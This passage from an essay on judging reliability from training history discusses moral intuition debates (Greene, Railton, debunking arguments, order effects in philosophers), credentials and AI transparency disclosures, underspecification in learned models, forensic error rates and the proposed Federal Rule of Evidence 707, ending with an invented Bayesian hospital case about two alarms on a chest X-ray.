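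Dale thinks Greene's distinction between familiar and unfamiliar problems is too unclear to be useful. Greene treats learning to drive as an unfamiliar problem, but a learner can already read signs, judge distances and coordinate her hands and eyes, and she has been a passenger for years. Even the most routine decision has something new about it. Climate change may be familiar to a climate scientist's daughter but not to her friend. People are also poor judges of their own minds, so they may not know how familiar a problem is to them. Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the concept.

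The lack of a sharp boundary is not a serious problem by itself, because Greene could say that the less relevant experience an intuition has behind it, the less weight it deserves. Dale's point about personal differences also treats thinking about an issue as if it were the kind of experience that trains a response. The daughter may have heard about climate change every day of her childhood without ever finding out whether her view of what we owe to future generations was right. But Butterfill's objection applies to degrees of familiarity too, since we would still need to know which experience is relevant.

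Greene suggests treating disagreement as a sign that a moral problem is unfamiliar. He argues that if two people know the relevant facts and still disagree about what to do, at least one of their automatic responses is going wrong. Unless they can tell whose, both should distrust their intuitions. Dale dismisses this test because people also disagree about familiar problems. The test can also miss unfamiliar problems. People in many cultures agree that pushing the man is worse than pulling the switch, yet Greene suspects that the footbridge case is unfamiliar. He might answer that many people feel torn about it, and he counts such inner conflicts as disagreement.

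Disagreement is better evidence that intuitions are wrong than that the problem is unfamiliar, but it is weak evidence of how many are wrong. Greene says that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. This is true of any two people who contradict each other. But if 90 per cent of people say yes and 10 per cent say no, the disagreement guarantees only that at least 10 per cent are wrong, and it doesn't show that the majority is right.

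Butterfill points out that we can still apply the principle without a list of unfamiliar problems, by following Hogarth's advice to trust intuitions that come from representative experience and plenty of valid feedback. But it is then difficult to say what would count as valid feedback for moral intuitions.

### What ordinary social life teaches

The philosopher Peter Railton is more optimistic about moral intuition. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that the brain's systems for learning through emotion are flexible and sensitive to evidence, and that intuitions can reflect a lifetime of social experience. He imagines a defence lawyer in a murder trial who has presented strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She comes to feel that her detached manner is the problem, speaks with feeling instead, and wins.

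Railton also defends a reaction that psychologists have used to make moral intuition look foolish. In a story by Jonathan Haidt, a brother and sister sleep together once, using several forms of contraception, and it does them no harm. Most people condemn them and keep doing so even when they struggle to give a reason. Railton replies that the pair took a reckless risk with their relationship, even though it turned out well, and that people may sense this without being able to explain it.

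Greene agrees that intuitions usually serve people well within their own group, because they have practised cooperation there all their lives. But he notes that Railton's lawyer was both persuasive and, presumably, in the right. A prosecutor with an equally fine sense of the jury could use its prejudices to convict an innocent man. Both lawyers learned what moves juries from verdicts, which are rater feedback on how persuasive they were, not an independent check on whether the outcome was just.

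Ordinary experience trains people well to predict how acts will affect others, but it is much less clear how well it trains them to judge which effects are justified. Someone who makes a cruel joke soon sees her friend's face fall, so she gets quick and fairly clear feedback about what hurts people. But if she tells him a painful truth and he is hurt, she can't learn from his reaction whether she should have told him. For that, she usually has only other people's opinions and her own later feelings.

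Greene thinks moral intuitions get their worst training on public controversies such as abortion and capital punishment. People learn which opinions their group rewards, so members of opposed groups can all receive consistent feedback and become more sure of contradictory views. Experience does sometimes correct such views. Railton suggests that many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage because friends, relatives and colleagues stopped hiding that they were gay, so people who had held false beliefs about gay couples now knew some. Greene accepts the example but thinks it may be unusual, because gay people are born into families of every political and religious kind, whereas people are less likely to discover that a close relative belongs to a different race.

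### Debunking arguments

Greene's argument gives people a reason to doubt a whole class of intuitions. Debunking arguments try to remove the justification for a particular belief by explaining where it came from. Jonathan Egeland mentions Freud's claim that belief in God comes from wishful thinking and is therefore not rational. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

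- Causal premise: some process explains why a person believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

A belief chosen by flipping a coin is unjustified because the coin has no connection with the truth. But an irrelevant cause in a belief's history undermines the belief only if it explains it so fully that it leaves no role for a process that tracks the truth. Kahane suggests that Einstein might never have developed the theory of relativity if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt the theory. Someone may also get an idea from a poor source and keep it for good reasons, as Kekulé did with the idea from his dream.

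Debunking is therefore strongest against beliefs that depend on intuition alone, as many basic moral beliefs seem to. Even then, it doesn't show that the belief is false, and the opposite belief may have an equally good debunking explanation.

In earlier work, Greene suggested that evolution had given people a strong reaction to hurting others at close range, but not to newer, indirect methods such as pulling a switch. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was possible a million years ago. Kahane calls the causal premise in such arguments "extremely ambitious", and by 2017 Greene had changed his mind about it. He now thought that the reaction came mainly from learning during a person's life, with genes affecting more general systems. He argues that this may do little to vindicate the reaction, but his change of mind shows that a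 plausible story about a belief's origin can need substantial revision within a few years.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, raises a more basic doubt about whether learning the cause of a belief matters by itself. He might explain why he thinks his friend's new baby is a boy by saying he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory is both a cause of his belief and his evidence for it.

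White also discusses a harder case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford generally accepted a certain distinction about meaning, while those who had studied at Harvard generally rejected it. He had gone to Oxford and accepted it, and he believed that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. This is disturbing, but the disagreement itself can explain why. Equally able people who knew the same arguments had reached the opposite conclusion, which would be a reason for doubt even if Cohen had no idea how he had come to his own view. By contrast, people today would have believed that the sun goes round the earth if they had been born in the thirteenth century, but this gives them no reason to doubt astronomy.

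On this view, the cause of a belief matters only if it reveals something else, such as missing evidence or an unreliable method. That fits the coin example well. But when an intuition has no other support, facts about its origin may be the only evidence of its reliability, so those facts can still matter a great deal even if White's doubt is justified.

Debunking arguments may also undermine too much. Evolution would have favoured animals that hate pain whether or not pain is bad, so the belief that pain is bad, which consequentialists usually need, seems as open to debunking as the aversion to pushing. Kahane argues that philosophers cannot use evolution against only the intuitions they dislike, because the same reasoning supports an argument against all evaluative beliefs. If the method works at all, it will radically change our views about value rather than undermine deontology and leave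 consequentialism intact.

The reasoning may even undermine itself, because the claim that a belief needs a truth-tracking origin is a philosophical claim, and no experience would show a philosopher that she was wrong about it. A more modest debunker can avoid both problems by challenging only intuitions for which there is specific evidence of distortion, for example by self-interest, but this supports much more limited conclusions.

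Kahane adds that these arguments assume objectivism, the view that moral truths do not depend on our attitudes. If there are no such truths, an intuition can't be faulted for failing to track them. Similarly, Butterfill says that on standard views of language, the automatic processes native speakers use for grammar can't systematically misrepresent it, because there is no grammar independent of them. If morality is similar, it makes little sense to call a moral problem unfamiliar. He still thinks philosophers should use careful experiments to establish what people's intuitions are, as linguists increasingly do, rather than consult their own.

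### Are philosophers trained to have good intuitions?

Experimental philosophers have found in surveys and experiments that people's verdicts on thought experiments can vary with irrelevant factors. A common reply, the expertise defence, is that most of these studies tested people with no philosophical training, and that philosophers should have better intuitions because they have spent years thinking about such cases.

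Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues (2010), in *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?*, used the psychology of expertise to assess this reply. As Shanteau's lists suggest, long training produces skill in some fields but not others, and people are bad at guessing which. Weinberg and colleagues considered three things that philosophers might gain from training: better-organised concepts, mastery of established theories, and practical skill in thinking about hypothetical cases. They found no good reason to believe that any of these protects philosophers from the errors found in other people. Mastery of a theory also has a drawback, because a philosopher whose theory determines her verdict on a case can't use that verdict as independent evidence for the theory.

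A philosophy student's training also looks like rater feedback. She learns the standard verdict on a famous case from her teachers, and if she disagrees, they may conclude that she has misunderstood it. Selection can also strengthen the consensus, if students who reject the standard verdicts tend not to become philosophers. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and most philosophers think that our reluctance to plug in shows that pleasure isn't all that matters. Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's observation that many undergraduates are unconvinced, and that few of them become philosophers.

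Suppose that 60 of 100 students find the example convincing and 40 don't. If 10 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second become philosophers, about 88 per cent of those philosophers will find it convincing, even though no one has learned anything. A similar process could make agreement among real philosophers look more impressive than it is.

Timothy Williamson defends the experts in *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof* (2011), arguing that trained philosophers are more likely to attend carefully to the details of a case and to see which matter. Weinberg and colleagues accept that training improves other skills, such as informal argument. Williamson thinks they need evidence that training works less well for thought experiments before they treat thought experiments more sceptically.

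Philosophers get feedback on how carefully they read a case. A colleague can show a philosopher that she overlooked a sentence or assumed something that isn't in the description. But once she has understood the case, nobody can correct her verdict in the same way. Philosophers may therefore have fractionated expertise, with skill in understanding cases but little or no advantage in judging them.

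### Order effects

The order in which someone reads two cases does not affect whether the cases differ morally, so researchers can test expertise by checking whether order changes people's judgements, without knowing which judgements are right. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) used this test in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, an online study of 324 people with a graduate degree in philosophy, 753 with a graduate degree in another subject and 1,389 with neither. Participants read pairs of moral scenarios in different orders and rated each act. Some pairs resembled the switch and footbridge cases. Others compared harmful acts with harmful omissions, or equally careless acts with different results.

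People who read a footbridge-type case before a switch-type case were more likely to rate the two acts as equally bad. Over the whole study, the order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. The order of the cases also substantially influenced whether the philosophers later accepted general principles related to them. Some philosophers had apparently adjusted their principles to fit judgements that depended partly on which case they had read first.

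In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers would do better if they stopped to think. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case or ways of describing it. They used trolley cases and a version of a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment on the disease problem, 72 per cent of people chose a programme that would certainly save 200 over a gamble with the same expected result. When they described the same certain outcome as 400 deaths, only 22 per cent chose it.

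Order and wording affected professional philosophers no less than other academics, and the delay made no clear difference. Familiarity with the problems, a stable prior opinion and claimed expertise on the specific issue did not help either. Philosophers probably can't detect this influence through introspection. Sackris and Dale argue that the ways personal and contextual factors affect moral verdicts show how little insight people have into their own judgements.

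Philosophers usually publish a view after years of debate with critics, which is very different from a short delay. The results also don't show that philosophers' judgements are mostly wrong. Suppose that 100 per cent of philosophers call two acts equally bad after reading them in one order, and 80 per cent do so after reading them in the other. The average error rate of the two groups is 10 per cent if the acts really are equally bad and 90 per cent if they aren't, with the same order effect in both cases. Stable judgements can also be wrong, so passing the test would not have established that philosophers were reliable.

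Later evidence is slightly more favourable to the experts. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. The ethicists still showed some of them, but had a small advantage in some cases. Their training may have helped them with part of the task, or less easily biased people may be more likely to become ethicists.

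### What could serve as feedback in philosophy

In *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium* (1998), Robert Cummins compared philosophical intuition to a scientific instrument. Galileo could check his telescope by looking at distant objects on earth and then going to see them. Cummins argued that philosophers could check intuition this way only if they had another means of finding the right answers, in which case they would no longer need intuition.

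Intuitions about uncheckable questions might still be tested indirectly, much as Galileo checked his telescope on things he could reach so that he could use it on things he couldn't. Some philosophical questions, such as some about the nature of space or the mind, have become questions for physicists or psychologists. If such questions eventually have checkable answers, a philosopher's record on them could be evidence about her intuitions on the rest. But her record would be relevant only if the uncheckable questions resembled the checkable ones, and success in predicting discoveries about perception is weak evidence of good judgement about whether to push a man off a bridge to save others.

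Mathematical intuitions get much better feedback than moral or philosophical ones. A mathematician often has a hunch that a statement is true long before anyone can prove it, and a proof or counterexample later shows whether she was right. A proof can correct a hunch even when every case checked supports it. In 1914, J. E. Littlewood proved that a standard formula for estimating how many prime numbers lie below a given number switches between too high and too low infinitely often. Yet the estimate is slightly too high for every large number that anyone has checked directly. Mathematicians have since located a switch near 10³¹⁶, far beyond any number they could have checked by counting primes.

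A mathematician who has seen many of her hunches proved or refuted has had training somewhat like a nurse's, though the answers may take years and some never come. But a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from certain axioms, not that the axioms are true, so mathematicians' intuitions about the axioms don't get the same correction.

Philosophers can use proof to test whether their intuitions are consistent. In population ethics, which concerns the value of having more or fewer people with better or worse lives, Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several principles that seem compelling one by one cannot all be true. If someone finds five jointly inconsistent principles obvious, her intuition is right about at most four of them. The proof gives her feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but it doesn't identify which principle is false. Philosophers usually rely on intuition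 again to decide which one to give up, choosing the one that seems least certain.

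## Assessing a judge whose history is incomplete

Philosophers know roughly how other philosophers were trained, but a juror listening to a fingerprint examiner, or a hospital buying an image classifier, may know little more than a job title or a product name. To judge reliability from training history, they have to rely on the parts of it that someone recorded and chose to release.

### Credentials in place of feedback

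The most common record is a credential, which rarely shows how often someone's judgements on real cases were right. The harder the credential was to get without skill, the better it can substitute for that information.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a certificate. Half of them would judge 95 per cent of cases correctly and the other half 75 per cent, and the exam consists of 20 cases. If the pass mark is 14, nearly all the better candidates pass, but so do 79 per cent of the weaker ones, and only 56 per cent of certificate holders are from the better half. If the pass mark is 18, 92 per cent of the better candidates and 9 per cent of the weaker ones pass, and the better half's share of certificates rises to 91 per cent. A client can't tell from the certificate which pass mark the examiners used. The pass rate would help, since it is 89 per cent with the lower mark and 51 per cent with the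 higher one, but a high pass rate could also mean that the candidates were good.

Benchmark scores work as credentials for learned systems, and they have the same weakness if the developer trained the system on the exam questions.

### What developers disclose

Language model developers could publish much of the missing history, but most publish little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a yearly assessment, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

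Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that the researchers added indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time, so the fall does not show that every company became more secretive. The website also gives the average as 41 instead of 40.

Silence about training data is weak evidence that the data is bad. Companies have commercial reasons to hide good data, and copyright lawsuits give them another reason to hide any data. If 80 per cent of developers with poor data withheld the details, and 70 per cent of those with good data did too, learning that a developer had withheld them would raise the probability of poor data only from 50 to 53 per cent. An observer should therefore rely on how similar systems usually perform rather than assume the worst.

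The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

The summary covers every stage of training. Developers give the approximate amount of each type of data, describe the languages it covers and state when they last collected any. They name the large public datasets they used and list the internet domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10 per cent. They also have to disclose whether they trained on users' data or on text from other AI models, and name any models on the market that produced that text.

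An observer could learn from this summary that a model's data ends before a change in the law, or that the model learned from the outputs of another model with a known fault. But the template mainly serves people such as copyright holders, who want to know whose work a developer used. Developers don't have to list individual documents or report how often a fact appears, so nobody could use the summary to count the facts that appear only once. It also doesn't show what the developers asked raters to reward, or whether those raters could recognise a wrong answer. A tenant could learn that a developer had collected pages from a Scottish government website, but not whether the pages on deposits were kept after filtering.

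### Alike in training, different in use

Even a complete history would leave some questions open. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a problem they called underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many different systems that do equally well on held-out test cases from the same source as the training data. The developer gets one of these systems, partly by chance, and can't tell from the usual test how it differs from the others.

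D'Amour and colleagues illustrated this with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infected people grows in proportion to

e^((β − 1/D)t)

where t is the time in days. Early case counts therefore reveal only the difference β − 1/D. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the difference is 0.2. If β is 0.4 and D is 5, it is also 0.2. Both versions fit the early data perfectly, but the model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in one case and about 15 per cent in the other. More early data of the same kind would not help to choose between them, whereas a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would.

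Learned systems have far more parameters than this, so they can fit the same data in many more ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of systems, varying only the random choices made during training, such as the starting values of some parameters. Copies that judged photographs of the retina about equally well on the standard test differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

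Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen found a much larger difference in a language experiment published the same year. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "The lawyer visited the doctor" and "The doctor visited the lawyer", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The training examples rarely penalised a copy for ignoring word order, so how much each copy ignored it depended on chance.

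In 2024, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues trained many models on random samples of the same data, including records used to predict reoffending. The models disagreed so much about some people that the decisions were effectively arbitrary. The researchers proposed combining the models' votes and giving no answer when the vote was too close.

A developer can apply the same idea before releasing a system by training several copies and looking for the kinds of cases where they disagree. Copies that agree may still share a mistake. Outsiders usually get only one copy, but they can test it on unusual cases that matter to them.

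### Doubts about unwelcome conclusions

Since every real history has gaps, anyone who dislikes a conclusion can find a reason to question its source. In 2011, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people descriptions of fictional scientists with impressive credentials. They kept each scientist's degrees and academic posts the same but varied the position he took on issues such as climate change. People were much more likely to accept a scientist as an expert if he took the position that was common among people who shared their values.

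Selective doubt can mislead even when each doubt is justified. Suppose ten equally good experts support a policy and ten oppose it, and close inspection would reveal a real weakness in half of the careers in each group. Someone who favors the policy and investigates only its opponents will reject five of them, leaving ten experts for the policy and five against. Each rejection is accurate, but the majority exists only because he didn't investigate the supporters too.

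An observer can reasonably check an improbable answer more carefully, even if it is also unwelcome. When a bedside monitor shows a heart rate of 400 in a patient who is chatting to her visitors, the reading itself is evidence that the monitor is faulty. To test whether he is being fair, the observer can ask whether he would have been as suspicious of an equally improbable answer that suited him. A more practical precaution is to decide, before hearing a judge's conclusion, which facts would discredit her, or to have someone who doesn't know the conclusion assess her history.

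### Forensic examiners and error rates

Courts have to decide whether to admit the judgement of people and machines whose histories they cannot fully inspect, and their treatment of forensic science shows how difficult this is. After terrorists bombed trains in Madrid in 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three highly experienced FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert endorsed the match. The Spanish police then matched the print to an Algerian man, and the FBI withdrew its identification. The examiners who checked the first examiner's work had known his conclusion, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

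In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reported on forensic methods that compare the features of evidence such as fingerprints, bullets and bite marks. It held that experience, certification, accreditation and good professional practice cannot replace measured evidence of accuracy. For methods that depend on human judgement, researchers have to get that evidence by testing examiners on many samples whose source the researchers know, and counting the mistakes.

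Casework can't provide this evidence because examiners seldom learn whether a match was correct. A conviction doesn't confirm the match, since the jury may have convicted because of the examiner's testimony. An examiner could therefore work for 30 years and, like the physician who spread typhoid, see her judgements seemingly confirmed by outcomes she helped cause.

PCAST found that fingerprint analysis had passed such tests, but with a higher error rate than many jurors would expect. In a study for the FBI, examiners wrongly declared a match in about 1 in 604 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people. In a study by the Miami-Dade police, the rate was 1 in 24, though many of those errors may have been clerical. Allowing for chance, PCAST said the true rates could be as high as 1 in 306 and 1 in 18.

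PCAST found only one suitably designed study of matching bullets and cartridge cases to a particular gun. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 22 of the 1,443 comparisons in which they reached a conclusion, or 1 in 66. They answered "inconclusive" in another 735, and counting those as error-free lowers the rate to 1 in 99. Researchers still dispute how to count such answers, because an examiner in a test can avoid mistakes by answering "inconclusive" on difficult samples that she would have decided in a real case.

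Practitioners rejected much of the report. The FBI and the Department of Justice accused PCAST of inventing its own criteria for validity, and firearms examiners said it had disregarded decades of research. PCAST had excluded many studies in which every test bullet came from one of the guns provided, because examiners could find some matches by elimination. They can't do that when the right gun may be missing. In a 2017 addendum, PCAST considered the objections and kept its main conclusions.

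The practitioners argued more convincingly that an average error rate from volunteers in a study doesn't show how accurate a particular examiner is, or how hard the sample in a particular case is to judge. The examiner's training and experience could help to answer those questions, but only by adjusting a measured error rate up or down, so a court needs that rate first. In 2023, Keith Monson and colleagues reported that firearms examiners in a larger study wrongly declared a match for 0.7 per cent of the bullets and 0.9 per cent of the cartridge cases that came from different guns. Even if one disagrees with how they treated inconclusive answers, this kind of study gives a court much more information than another decade of casework would.

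### Rule 702 and machines without a witness

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness in a US federal court can qualify as an expert through experience or training. The side calling her must also show that, more likely than not, her testimony will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Official guidance from 2000 adds that an expert who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to her conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis for that conclusion.

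Rule 702 was written for witnesses who testify as experts, but machines now produce similar conclusions without a witness. A technician might run a facial recognition program and print the result without knowing how the program works. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. If nobody testifies as an expert, the rule doesn't clearly apply.

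In August 2025 the judiciary published a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025), by the judge who chairs the committee, contains the text. If Rule 702 would have applied to a witness giving the same evidence, the draft would have admitted "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

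The committee revised the draft in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new version covers products of artificial intelligence instead of everything generated by a machine, drops the exemption for simple instruments and repeats the four requirements in full. The side offering the evidence would have to give notice and, ordinarily, provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

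An accompanying note advises judges to consider whether the training data sufficiently represents the population involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether the other side has enough information about how it works.

The answers to these questions about training and testing are different kinds of evidence. Suppose a prosecutor offers a facial recognition match for a 70-year-old man. If few older faces appeared in the training data, the judge has good reason to doubt the match. Even if many did, the program could still be poor at recognising them because of underspecification. A test on several hundred pairs of older faces would directly measure how well the program recognises them, and a good result would make the composition of the training data much less important.

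The note largely accepts this. It advises judges to exclude an unexplained result in most cases, but an expert can overcome this by showing how developers trained the system and establishing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. Both the December 2025 version and the revised version compare such results with testimony based on experience.

A small change in wording is harder to defend. In December, the committee suggested that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is "reliable — or unreliable —" merely because a machine produced it. The May version warns only against assuming that it is reliable. Jurors may well be more inclined to trust machines too much, but the report doesn't establish this, and the December wording would have warned them against both mistakes.

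### Objections to the new rule

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. According to the minutes of its May meeting, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it.

Many critics thought proposed Rule 707 covered too much. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that an ordinary computer printout is literally machine-generated. The National Law Review reports that the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' association that wrote the comment letter *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), worried about evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage. The revised wording deals with some of this, but it defines AI to include any machine-based system that makes predictions for a human-defined objective, which could still cover a lot of ordinary software.

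Other critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that lawyers can already do so, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. A witness at a January hearing argued that machines need their own standards instead of ones written for human experts (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The committee thought separate standards would cause confusion because the same AI result would face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

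Commenters also disagreed about timing. In its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, asked the committee to pause because the technology is changing so quickly. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

The rule would also depend on companies releasing what courts need. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that the makers of many of the best forensic tools are reluctant to reveal their methods, while a hearing under Rule 707 would probably require error rates, validation studies and the composition of the training data. Unlike most observers, a court can refuse to admit the result, which gives the company's customers a reason to demand the information.

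On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to seek comments on the revised version yet. The National Law Review reports that the Standing Committee, which oversees it, met on 3 and 4 June and sent the rule back for further study. Technical experts and lawyers discussed the rule in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. In early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

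Ontario may act sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee that worked on the proposal, describes draft rules for civil cases. The rules would require parties to disclose which AI system they used, what prompts they gave it and how its developers trained it. A party using a commercial language model can supply the prompts, but probably knows only what the developer has published about its training.

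### One scan and two alarms

An invented hospital case shows how an observer can reason when the record has gaps. A breathless patient has a chest X-ray late at night. The radiologist on duty and an image classifier both flag a partly collapsed lung, without giving reasons. The treatment is to push a tube into the chest, which can injure a patient whose lung has not collapsed. The doctors will do this at once if the probability of a collapsed lung is at least 80 per cent. Otherwise they will wait two hours for a CT scan, which would settle the question.

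About 5 per cent of such patients have a collapsed lung. On past scans with confirmed answers, the radiologist raised the alarm for 80 per cent of collapsed lungs and 5 per cent of other patients. The classifier's maker reports rates of 90 and 10 per cent for the classifier. The radiologist is therefore 16 times as likely to raise the alarm if the lung has collapsed as if it hasn't, and the classifier is 9 times as likely.

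The odds of a collapsed lung start at 1 to 19. If the two judges make their errors independently, the odds after both alarms are 16 × 9 to 19, or 144 to 19, a probability of 88 per cent. The doctors should treat the patient at once, but several missing facts could change this.

| What the hospital finds out | Probability of a collapsed lung | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more, and it assumes independent errors | 88% | Treat |
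| The radiologist saw the classifier's alarm and simply accepted it | 32% | Wait for CT |
| Folds of skin mislead both judges in 2% of healthy patients | 65% | Wait for CT |
| The classifier detects only 30% of collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube | 72% | Wait for CT |
| The radiologist really detects 60% of collapsed lungs, not 80% | 85% | Treat |

If the radiologist saw the classifier's alarm before deciding and merely agreed with it, the two should count as one alarm. The hospital can ask her whether she saw it first, or compare the times at which the computer displayed the alarm and she opened the scan. It would be better to have her record her opinion before she sees the alarm.

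Agreement between two judges is also weaker evidence when their errors have a common cause. For example, a fold of skin on an X-ray can look like the edge of a collapsed lung and mislead both judges. If their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm for only 0.5 per cent of healthy patients, and they would be 144 times as likely to agree that a lung had collapsed when it had as when it hadn't. If shared errors raise the joint false alarm rate to 2 per cent, that ratio falls to 36.

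The question about chest tubes comes from a 2020 study by Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of a classifier for collapsed lungs. Most of the positive scans in its test data showed patients who already had a tube, because doctors had started treatment. When given one scan with a collapsed lung and one without, the classifier scored the collapsed lung higher 94 per cent of the time if that patient had a tube, but 77 per cent if not. Tonight's patient has no tube, so the maker's overall figure could be correct and still badly overstate the value of this alarm. The hospital should ask the maker for separate results on patients without tubes.

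The radiologist's own record may be too favourable because doctors order CT scans mainly for patients they suspect have something wrong. Collapsed lungs that she and everyone else missed may never have entered the record. Correcting the figure from 80 to 60 per cent doesn't change the decision here, so the hospital doesn't need to delay treatment to investigate the record.

Facts about the patient can matter as much as facts about the judges. If a surgeon had taken a needle sample from the patient's lung that morning, the initial probability might be 20 per cent instead of 5. The probability after both judges raised the alarm would then be 90 per cent, even if folds of skin sometimes mislead them both. Knowing which medical school the radiologist attended or how many images the classifier was trained on would make very little difference, because both judges already have records on cases with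 confirmed answers.

Suppose the hospital replaced its X-ray machine last week. Neither judge's record includes scans from the new machine, and even a full list of the classifier's training images could not show how this copy will respond to them. The radiologist may adapt quickly, but her history doesn't show whether she will. The hospital could no longer justify any figure in the table and would need to test both judges on scans from the new machine.

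The test should include patients whose X-rays neither judge flagged, because it would otherwise leave out the collapsed lungs that both missed. Scanning everyone would expose healthy people to unnecessary radiation, so the hospital could use patients who had a CT scan for another reason, such as an injury. If 5 per cent of them have a collapsed lung, it would need about 400 patients to get 20 cases. If the classifier detects 18 of the 20, its true detection rate is probably between 70 and 97 per cent. If it detects 6, the range is about 15 to 52 per cent. Twenty cases are enough to reveal a serious failure, but not to confirm the maker's figure of 90 per cent. Collecting them would take months, so tonight's patient should have the CT scan unless his condition becomes too dangerous to wait for it.
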